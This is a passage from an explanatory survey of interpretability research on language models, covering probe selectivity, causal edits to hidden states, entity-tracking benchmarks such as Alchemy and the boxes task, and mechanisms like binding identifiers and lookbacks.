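All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large network is also good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, explains that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell where the probe's success comes from. Low selectivity therefore does not show that the information is missing.

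Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control task too unlike real language and that the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored as the least selective on the control task, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a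 measure that reflects both final accuracy and the effort needed to extract the labels.

A good control accounts for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, so they had detected something besides position.

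### Does the model keep track, or does the decoder?

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a decoder, a program that reads information out of hidden states, can do by itself. The task is to locate each object after every sentence in stories from bAbI, a collection of simple artificial stories. The stories have four people, three objects and six rooms. The example below follows the same pattern.

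| Sentence | Mary's location | Who holds the football | Football's location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary went to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | garden | Mary | garden |
| Mary put down the football. | garden | nobody | garden |
| Mary went to the office. | office | nobody | garden |

Liu ran the stories through Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B without changing its weights, then gave the decoders the hidden state from a middle layer at the end of each sentence. A linear probe that predicted object locations directly was right 42.0% of the time on 1,200 test stories, but it never got a whole story right. Guessing at random among the six rooms and "unknown" would be right about 14% of the time, though always guessing the most common label would do better.

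Liu then trained decoders to predict people's locations and object holders separately. A fixed rule combined the two predictions by placing a held object wherever its holder was and leaving any other object where it had been. When small neural networks made an independent prediction for each sentence, this method reached 46.2% accuracy. The networks identified holders 74.6% of the time but people's locations only 50.9% of the time, and errors in either can put an object in the wrong room.

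The next decoders also scored the transitions between sentences. With fixed transition scores, which capture the general tendency of things to stay put, accuracy rose to 67.4%. It reached 98.1% when the transition scores could depend on the hidden state for the current sentence. At "Mary went to the garden", this decoder can switch Mary's location to the garden and keep it there until she moves again. It got every location right in 82.8% of the stories. A version that used only the sentences up to the current one still reached 97.3% accuracy.

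In the 98.1% result, the decoder can store where everyone is and the fixed rule moves the objects, so the model only has to supply information about what happens in the current sentence. Liu tested this by replacing the hidden states with the current sentence's input embeddings, the starting vectors that contain nothing about earlier sentences. Accuracy rose slightly to 98.5%, so the 98.1% is no evidence that Qwen tracks the objects. Hewitt and Liang's control task might well have missed the problem, because it detects decoders that memorise labels and this one performs a calculation.

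The 46.2% doesn't show that Qwen fails to track the objects, either. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to store the football's location again at every full stop. It may also store the location in a form these decoders could not use.

Liu acknowledges that accurate reconstruction does not prove the model maintains these states, and that the decoders differ in training labels and size as well as in their use of the rule. The stories are also artificial, with a small vocabulary, and Qwen may have seen some of them in training. Liu concludes that finding out how models use such states will require interventions.

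### Editing a hidden state

In the simplest intervention, researchers add a direction v to a hidden state, with a number α that sets the strength:

h′ = h + αv

In the earlier example, h was (1, 0) and the probe gave "key in chest" a probability of 0.88. Let v be (−1, 1), which points from "key in chest" towards "chest empty". With α = 1, the hidden state becomes (0, 1), and the probe gives "chest empty" a probability of 0.88. With α = 0.5, it becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the probe gives each answer 0.5, so this edit removes the information that the probe relied on. To remove a direction in general, researchers subtract each hidden state's component along it, so α varies between states.

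So far, only the probe's output has changed. We can test whether the model uses this direction by checking whether the model's output changes too. If the model uses it to keep track of the chest, moving the state towards "chest empty" should make the model less likely to continue the story with someone taking the key out.

Harding requires the output to change in the way the explanation predicts. Suppose researchers remove a model's information about whether a noun is singular or plural, then have it continue "The man with the children". If the model had been using that information, it should become unsure whether to write "is" or "are". If it switches from "is" to "was" instead, the edit has changed something other than what the researchers meant to test. Harding also recommends training probes for other properties, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, and checking that their predictions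 stay roughly the same after the edit.

Researchers can also test for error by editing a hidden state. If BERT rejected the sentence about waltzes because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, pushing the hidden state towards "noun" should raise the probability it gives to the sentence being grammatical. Testing for exploited structure takes more than one edit, because researchers have to show that the model uses the relations between states.

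If nothing changes after an edit, the model may still have been using the information. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and a lightning strike at the same time, where preventing only one would not save the house. Likewise, a model may have a second copy of the information, or it may store some of it in a form the edit did not remove. In one study that Harding cites, researchers removed everything a linear probe could find about a property, but a nonlinear probe could still predict it.

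### An edit can create a state the model never enters by itself

An edit may move a hidden state far from its usual values. Harding notes that this can make the model behave strangely and that the effect can grow from layer to layer. In a 2024 experiment Yetman describes, researchers found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and increased the pattern to ten times its original value. The model then identified itself as the bridge. The experiment shows that the pattern could affect what the model wrote, but it is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strength.

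Researchers can keep their edits small and compare them with random edits of the same size, as Beckmann and colleagues did in some of their experiments. If the random edits have the same effect, the chosen direction is probably not special.

Researchers can also copy in a hidden state that the model itself produced while processing another text, such as a story in which the chest really is empty. That state may never have occurred in combination with the rest of the new story. Harding adds that this method assumes the copied state was correct, which is a problem if the aim is to find out when a model's states are wrong.

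The more specific the change in output, the harder it is to explain as a side effect of an unusual state. Random damage can easily make a model write worse stories, but is much less likely to make it treat the chest as empty while getting the rest of the room right. However, this shows only that the model can use the edited state. If removing the information causes the predicted errors but leaves other abilities intact, that is better evidence that the model normally relies on it.

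## Whether models keep track of the situation a text describes

Li and colleagues, who wrote the story of the key and the chest, used both a probe and an edit to look for representations of described situations in two language models, Facebook's BART and Google's T5. Both models were trained to restore passages with parts missing. Each has an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes a continuation from the encoder's hidden states. The encoder has no causal mask, so the hidden states on the first description of an object can include information about what happens to the object later.

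### Beakers and rooms

Each text in one set, Alchemy, lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. For example, if the first beaker has 1 unit of green liquid and the third has 3 units of red, pouring the third into the first and mixing leaves 4 units of brown in the first and none in the third. The other texts come from TextWorld, which generates text-based games in which a player handles objects in rooms. The player may not have explored everything, so some propositions stay unknown, such as whether an old key fits a door.

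Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the models, which means that they trained them further on these texts. The models learned to predict the next instruction or the next turn of the game, but they never saw labels for what was in each beaker. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a probe with three parts:

- An embedder turns a proposition into a vector. It writes the proposition as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", runs the sentence through the same encoder and averages the hidden states.
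- A localizer picks the hidden states to examine. For a beaker, it averages those on the words that first described the beaker. For an object in TextWorld, it averages those on every mention.
- A linear classifier compares the two vectors and labels the proposition true, false or unknown.

The table shows how often the probe got everything right about one entity, and how often it got everything right about the whole situation.

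| | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, one entity or pair | TextWorld, whole state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Always guessing the most common state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

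The scores for all seven beakers are low partly because a probe must get every beaker right at once. A probe that got each beaker right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 0.75⁷ ≈ 13% of the time. It is more worrying that the probes score only about 12 points higher than the 62.7% achieved by assuming that nothing changed.

Most of that lead came from the models' original training on general text. Without fine-tuning, T5 reached 74.1% on single beakers, while a network trained only on the fine-tuning data reached 62.8%. Information about a beaker's contents was mostly in the description of that beaker. When applied to the description of a different beaker, the probe did barely better than guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, however, the probe could recover an object's state from mentions of another object almost as well as from mentions of the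 object itself.

### Editing two beakers at once

To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same starting contents. One text ended by draining one beaker, and the other by draining a different one. They ran both texts through the encoder. In the hidden states for the first text, they then replaced the states for the description of the second text's drained beaker with the corresponding states from the second text. The result corresponds to a situation in which both beakers are empty, which neither text describes.

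The decoder then wrote the next instruction. If it treated both beakers as empty, it should not drain, pour or mix either one. With the mixed states, 75.4% of T5's instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts. For BART the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. This is good evidence that the decoder uses what the encoder stores at the words describing a beaker, though it is less clear what the encoder stores there.

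### Few of the beakers needed tracking

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reexamined the Alchemy results and sorted the cases by difficulty. Entity tracking means following the changing states of the people and things in a text. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% had started with some liquid and ended up empty. A model can predict these from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before.

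In the remaining 12.4% of cases, a model has to combine the starting contents with what happened later. The probe was right in 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the hard ones.

This result undermines the claim that the Alchemy probe had found a representation of a changing situation. But it doesn't show that the models failed to track the situation, and Kim and Schuster say the setup may be at fault. Many hard cases require adding up units and applying the rule that red and green make brown, so a model could track every pour and still get the answer wrong. The probe was also trained mostly on easy cases.

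Kim and Schuster found similar problems in the other two experiments. Some TextWorld facts never vary (the chest of drawers is always in the bedroom), and many others nearly always have the same answer. Guessing the most common answer gave 88.5% accuracy even on the propositions that do vary, which makes the 96.9% result less impressive. But something in the trained model helped, because a probe on T5 got 53.8% of whole states right, while a probe on a random network, which can learn the same regularities, got only 11.3%.

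The states copied in the edit always came from a text in which somebody had drained the beaker completely, so the encoder may only have marked the beaker as "drained" without computing how much was left. Even so, it had attached the mark to the right beaker, and the decoder used it. To show that the encoder computes the amount, researchers would have to repeat the edit with instructions that don't reveal the final state.

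### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster then designed a test that relies on a model's answers instead of a probe. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes up to 12 operations, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 6 contains". The model has to name every object in the box and no others. In one of their examples, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. Someone moves the glass to Box 4 and later moves a guitar from Box 2 to Box 6, so the right answer is the guitar and the knife.

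They built in four safeguards against shortcuts:

- Ordinary text should not suggest the answer. Eggs often end up in bowls, but nothing about guitars points to Box 6.
- No single word should settle the answer. The task has no equivalent of "drain".
- The worked examples and the test should share few words. In one version, one of them is about cars in boxes and the other is about furbies in containers.
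- Copying the pattern of an example and swapping in new names should not work. No example starts with the same number of objects in each box as a test item.

The baseline was also hard to beat, because it chose up to three objects from those that had appeared in the same clause as the box, rather than from all the objects in the text.

GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the box's initial contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline. It still got the full contents right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box, and it did only slightly worse when the examples and the test used different words. Kim and Schuster also tried instructions that require knowing what each box contains, such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6". GPT-3.5 handled some of these, but its accuracy fell towards the baseline as the number of operations increased. GPT-4 did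 considerably better on all versions.

After fine-tuning on boxes, T5, the model from the beaker study, was almost perfect on new boxes described in the same way. A network with the same design but random starting weights mostly answered that the box was empty, so T5's earlier training must have helped. But T5 did no better than the baseline when the training texts had at most two operations and also used different words from the test.

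### Does tracking depend on training with code?

Training on computer code may explain why GPT-3.5 succeeded where GPT-3 failed. Kim and Schuster compared six models from the two families, and the three that OpenAI had trained on large amounts of code all did better than the three it had trained mainly on ordinary text. Training on human feedback is an unlikely explanation, because one of the successful models had received none.

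OpenAI had published little about these models, so they may have differed in other ways. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open models with versions trained further on code. The code training clearly helped Llama 2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights) and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, but it helped the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Google's Gemma only slightly. Further training on mathematics gave little or no benefit, although some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, was right 64.9% of the time when at least one operation had affected the box.

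The original Llama with 7 billion parameters was right 97.9% of the time when nothing had happened to the box and 4.3% of the time when something had, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

One plausible explanation is that code gives a model more practice at tracking changes. If a program sets x to 5, later sets it to 7, and then prints x, predicting the output requires the current value. Stories contain changes too, but a model can often predict the next word without following them. Some researchers have suggested that code also provides a kind of grounding, a connection between symbols and what they stand for, although a model trained on a program's text does not observe the program running.

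### Stories about tidying a room

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that the boxes task was closer to running a program than to reading. They wrote templates for short stories in which someone tidies a room. In the simplest stories, Dora puts a book into a basket. The most complex stories have four objects and four containers, and the character finds new objects while moving others.

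The researchers asked about each story in two formats. In the naming format, the reader completes a sentence such as "The book is in the". In the choosing format, people pick one of two answers. For a language model, the researchers instead compare the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character later takes the object from the right container and one in which the character takes it from a wrong one. Guessing in the choosing format would be right half the time.

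Forty-eight people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. They averaged 75.3% in the naming format and 79.3% in the choosing format, in each case excluding anyone who scored below 50% on that format. In the naming format, accuracy fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth, the highest that people saw. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to have come from the number of things to follow.

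In Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size, accuracy in the choosing format rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The model with 410 million parameters matched people, though it was far smaller than the smallest models that succeeded on the boxes task. Like people, the Pythia models did worse on more complicated stories. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with around 70 billion parameters, were close to perfect at every level in both formats.

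A model might guess from common pairings of objects and places, such as keys and drawers. To test this, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words like "pothlard", or with things not kept in drawers, such as a volcano, a squid or justice. The models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the ordinary ones, but their accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points. Familiar pairings evidently did not explain their success.

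However, the people in the "human-level" comparison had to read quickly and then answer. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, as a transformer can, and say that they had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread.

### Why the two tasks disagree

A model has to say where an object is in the stories, and what a box holds in the boxes task. The location of an object is easier to look up. In one story, Sophia puts a key into a blue basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. Taking the destination from the last sentence that mentions the key gives the right answer, and the same rule works for every example question that Drożdż and Heilbron print. It would fail if Sophia put the key in a box and then carried the box elsewhere, but their stories contain no such moves.

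To work out what is in a box after several operations, a model has to start with the original contents, add whatever was put in and remove whatever was taken out, because no single sentence gives the final contents. It also has to get the whole set right. If it were right about each of three objects 80% of the time, independently, it would get all three right only about half the time.

Scores also depend on the format. Pythia did well at choosing but performed at or below chance at naming, probably because it had not been trained to answer questions. OLMo 2, another open family, comes in versions with and without training to follow instructions. That training raised naming scores by up to 52 points but did not improve choosing, where the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Millière and Buckner point out that performance can overstate a model's competence, if the model used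 a shortcut, or understate it. The failure of GPT-3 and Flan-T5 on the boxes is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed, because they may have followed some of the changes but been unable to list the results.

Choosing between continuations can also be too easy. In one of the printed examples, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer that the story never mentioned. A model would get this right if it assigned higher probability to any container already in the text. Other examples are harder to pass this way. In one, a watch moves from a bag to a basket, and the wrong answer is the bag, which the story mentions more often. The invented words do not address this shortcut, because they replace only the objects.

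The stories show that fairly small models can connect an object in ordinary prose with its latest location. Success on the box task is better evidence that a model combines several changes. The stories don't settle the question about code, since the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included code. Neither task shows how the models reach their answers. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that earlier studies of the mechanism had looked only at unchanging facts or at toy models.

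### When a description contradicts the training data

A volcano in a drawer is strange, but moving it works the same way as moving a book. A text that changes the rules is a harder case. If a model uses the situation in the prompt, it should be able to follow the new rules even though most of its training data followed the old ones.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made altered versions of 11 tasks. For example, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, which has no digit 9, so 14 + 15 is 30 instead of 29. They also changed the starting positions in chess, the tuning of a guitar and the meaning of compass directions. For each task, they added a simple check for comprehension of the change, such as asking which number comes next in base 9.

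The table gives some of the results for GPT-4 when it was prompted to think step by step. In the compass task, the prompt described where three objects were, using directions such as north and east, and the model had to give coordinates for all three. In the logic task, the model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from premises that either agreed or conflicted with common sense.

| Task and change | Usual version | Altered version | Check |
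| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition in base 16 | 98.2% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Addition in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| East and west swapped | 98.0% | 23.0% | 100% |
| All directions reversed | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Premises against common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The compass results are the most relevant here, because the task is to build a layout from a description. GPT-4 could state the new directions perfectly but often failed to apply them. Wu and colleagues suggest that swapping north and south hurt performance less because some graphics software has a vertical axis that points down, so the training data probably contained similar cases. GPT-4 also did better in base 16 than in base 9, and base 16 is more common in computing.

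The altered tasks may be somewhat harder in themselves, and people might also need more time for them. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose substantially, to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, since most altered scores were still better than guessing. These models date from early 2023, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current models.

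### Rearranging words inside the model

A prompt can also change how a model represents familiar words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then generated a long list of words by moving repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, had to predict the next word from this list alone, without a description of the grid.

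For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states from its appearances in the last 50 words of the list, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list got longer, the plot came to look like the grid. In another experiment, they arranged the words in a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The model's representations of the two were close together in an early layer, presumably because both are fruit, but nearly opposite each other by layer 26.

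To measure this, they added up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbours i and j

Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" stand in a row, and each hidden state is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, then E = 1² + 1² = 2. If "car" and "bird" swap numbers, E = 2² + 1² = 5. A lower E means that words next to each other on the grid have closer hidden states. E would also be zero if all the hidden states were identical, but the plots show that they are not. In Llama, E reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly.

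Words can keep their old meanings in a model's representations even when the text gives them new ones. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions in Llama's representations still showed the normal week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth directions. Even so, Llama's predictions followed the new order when the list was long enough.

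A model could also make good predictions by copying. If "apple" came before "car" earlier in the list, then "car" is a safe guess after "apple". Park and colleagues calculated how accuracy would grow if the model copied this way, but Llama's accuracy followed a different curve, rising slowly and then quickly. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested the two explanations by mixing walks from two layouts. The hidden states reflected both layouts at once, which would be surprising if the model only copied. Edits along the direction that separates the layouts also shifted the predictions towards the intended layout, while control edits of the same size did not. They think copying and inferring the layout happen in parallel.

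A model may represent the grid but struggle to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same rearrangement in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2. The models predicted valid next words when the list was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they then had to answer, although their hidden states matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

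In a second task, the prompt continued with pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "go two steps down the grid", and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, they scored about 40%. Some scored above 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The hidden states also matched the grid less well for words in the pairs than for words in the list. In Harding's terms, the states carried information about the grid, but the models made little use of it outside the task that had produced it. Lepori and colleagues also tested leading reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These could find and apply the rule, but not reliably.

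## How models tie facts to entities and update them

To follow a story about objects in boxes, a model has to connect each object with the right box and revise those connections when something moves. The first task, binding, is necessary even when nothing changes. If a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, it has to connect each person with the right country to work out that Bob lives in Bangkok. The little research on how trained language models handle the second task, updating, suggests that they do much of it only when a question comes up.

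### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks the words that belong together. "Alice" and "France" get markers for the first pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get markers for the second. They called the markers binding identifiers and suggested that the model simply adds them to the hidden states:

hidden state of a person = f(person) + b(k)

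hidden state of a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, f and g give the part that represents the person or country itself, and b(k) and c(k) are the markers. When the question is about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker has the same k as Bob's.

If the model adds the markers, subtraction should isolate them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the hidden states of countries that came second in their texts and subtracted the average for countries that came first. The countries cancel out, which leaves c(1) − c(0). Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" swaps their markers, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the answer that fits the original text, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

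| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' markers | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's markers | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same as "swap both", but with random directions | 97% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of markers puts each country back with its original person, and accuracy recovers. This suggests that the edits don't merely damage the hidden states, since two edits should then have been worse than one. The answers also combine both kinds of information a model has. Because the text never mentions Bangkok, the model has to take the pairing of person and country from its hidden states and the capital from its weights.

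The markers that tie facts to entities, called binding identifiers, are fairly general. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with estimated ones. Accuracy was 88% when the estimates came from the same task, 80% from a task about fruit, 71% from one about coloured shapes and 47% from short biographies. Guessing would give 33%. They found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but in one question format the model used a different mechanism.

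### From the box to the object

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gets from a box to its contents. They used a version of the boxes task in which nothing moves and the text ends with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Four groups of attention heads do most of the work:

- Structure readers, at the first mention of Box F, collect information from that clause.
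- Position detectors, at the second mention of Box F, pick up the clause's place in the list.
- Position transmitters carry this information to the last word, "the".
- Value fetchers use it to attend to the right object and copy it into the answer.

The four groups contain 72 heads. Replacing the output of all the other attention heads with their average outputs left accuracy at 66%, the same as for the full model. Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0%. The role of the structure readers is the least certain, because the only evidence for it is which words these heads attend to.

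To find out what the position heads pass on, the researchers took the heads' outputs from a text in which the right answer was third in the list and copied them into the model's run on the original text. The model then tended to name the third object in the original list. Further training on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. After this training, the same 72 heads reached 73% by themselves, so the training seems to have improved a mechanism the model already had.

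This reliance on position is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that changing the position codes of the words hardly affected the answers, because a word's place in a list is different from its position in the text. A hidden state can contain a marker for "second pair", and that marker stays the same when researchers change the position codes.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version of this process, called a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where one copy of a number goes on the coat and the other goes to the coat's owner. One copy of a reference (the address) is stored in an earlier token's hidden state with some useful information (the payload), and the other copy (the pointer) is stored in a later token's hidden state. The pointer produces a query that matches the key produced by the address, so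 attention copies the payload to the later token.

In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To answer a question about Carla's cup, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses two steps, called look-backs. It first uses the markers for "second character" and "second object" to find a marker for "second drink", then uses that marker to find the word "coffee". The researchers tested this by copying in the last token's hidden state from another story, in which the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink. When they copied it in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". Since "beer" was not the right answer to either question, the middle layers must have held a reference to the first drink rather than the drink itself. Each test used 80 stories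 that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes.

### Three ways to find an item

Place in the list is less reliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of 20 items and found that models combine three mechanisms. They designed pairs of texts to tell them apart:

| Place in list | Original text | Other text |
| --- | --- | --- |
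| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's hidden state from the other text into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer. If this state stands for "second in the list", the answer should be "jam". If it stands for "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". They call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive, respectively.

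The model needs the reflexive mechanism because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state on "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, which comes later. To answer who loves tea, the model therefore can't search for a name with tea attached, and instead needs a pointer to "Tim" that it computed earlier.

In Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there were close to the right place, so the positional signal was blurred but not absent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of item i:

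score(i) = w × (bell curve centred on the positional match) + (lexical bonus, if i is the lexical match) + (reflexive bonus, if i is the reflexive match)

The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. This formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely. The same mix appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Adding a lot of filler text between the items weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one even less precise, which may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

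### Updating without a running record

None of these texts changes a fact that the model has already bound. Tang and colleagues studied texts with such changes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* In their example, Box 1 starts with a peach and Box 0 with an apple. The text then says to put a watch into Box 1, remove a jar from Box 2 and move the apple to Box 1. It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. A model could answer by keeping a running record of all seven boxes, or by gathering the information about Box 1 only once the question appears.

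The researchers trained probes on the hidden state of the final "the" in Code Llama 13B. Probes for which box held each object stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects in the text, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for whether each object was in the queried box reached about 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. The hidden state seemed to contain information about the contents of the queried box but little about which objects were in the other boxes.

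The 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because most objects in a text are not in the queried box and a probe can score well by nearly always answering no. These probes detected 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they assigned to it were there. Still, similar probes did much worse at the box labels within the instructions, where they detected only 29% of the objects and only 13% of their assignments were correct. The contents of a box evidently become much easier for a probe to read once the text reaches a query about that box.

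Tang and colleagues concluded that the models combine the relevant information in parallel. If a model instead worked through the changes one at a time after reading the question, it would represent the peach in an early layer, the peach and the watch in a later one, and all three objects after that. Probes for the earlier contents should then do best in earlier layers. They did not, and the pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

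Code Llama was poor at this task, though. It named the full contents of non-empty boxes only 12.6% of the time after one change to the queried box. Llama 3.1 scored 91.3% when the prompt included two worked examples, but only 28.8% in the format used for probing. The test across layers included only correct answers, which helps, but a model that did the task reliably might work differently. High scores alone wouldn't show whether a model keeps a running record. The 70-billion-parameter models that Drożdż and Heilbron tested were nearly perfect at locating objects in stories, which they could have done with or without one.

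### Removing an object from every box at once

Tang and colleagues found that putting an object into a box works much like describing the box's initial contents, with the same four types of attention heads and the same kind of positional information. Removing an object works differently, as Code Llama seems to mark it in a way that makes it less likely to appear in the answer.

Probes detected information about the removal at both the word for the object and the label of the box. Erasing this information at the object word brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box label had no effect. The model therefore seems to suppress the removed object in general, not just in the box it was taken from.

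This shortcut works in the original task because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. The researchers predicted that it would fail in three other situations, and tested each with 300 texts. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer, and how often erasing the mark corrected this error.

| Situation | Failures, Code Llama 13B | Failures, Llama 3.1 70B | Repaired, Code Llama 13B | Repaired, Llama 3.1 70B |
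| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text says to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the one in Box 0 is removed. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The peach is removed from Box 1 and then put in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The case with two pills is the clearest evidence, because the text leaves no doubt that one pill remains. The instruction about the hat makes no sense as written, and a human reader might also be unsure what to do with it. Llama 3.1 almost never failed in the third case, so its 50% repair rate there is based on only a few texts. The repair rates come from whichever layer worked best, which inflates them. Even so, the researchers used what they found inside the model to predict errors that the original test could not have revealed.

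### Composing swaps

The instructions in these texts name the objects, which makes shortcuts possible, but an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes does not. Suppose five boxes contain an apple, a book, a clock, a drum and an egg, and the drum and the egg stay where they are.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | apple | book | clock |
| Swap Boxes 1 and 2 | book | apple | clock |
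| Swap Boxes 2 and 3 | book | clock | apple |
| Swap Boxes 1 and 3 | apple | clock | book |

A model cannot find the book by searching for the last instruction that mentions it, because no instruction mentions the book. The order of the swaps also matters. If the first two swaps happened in the opposite order, the book would end up in Box 1 instead of Box 3.

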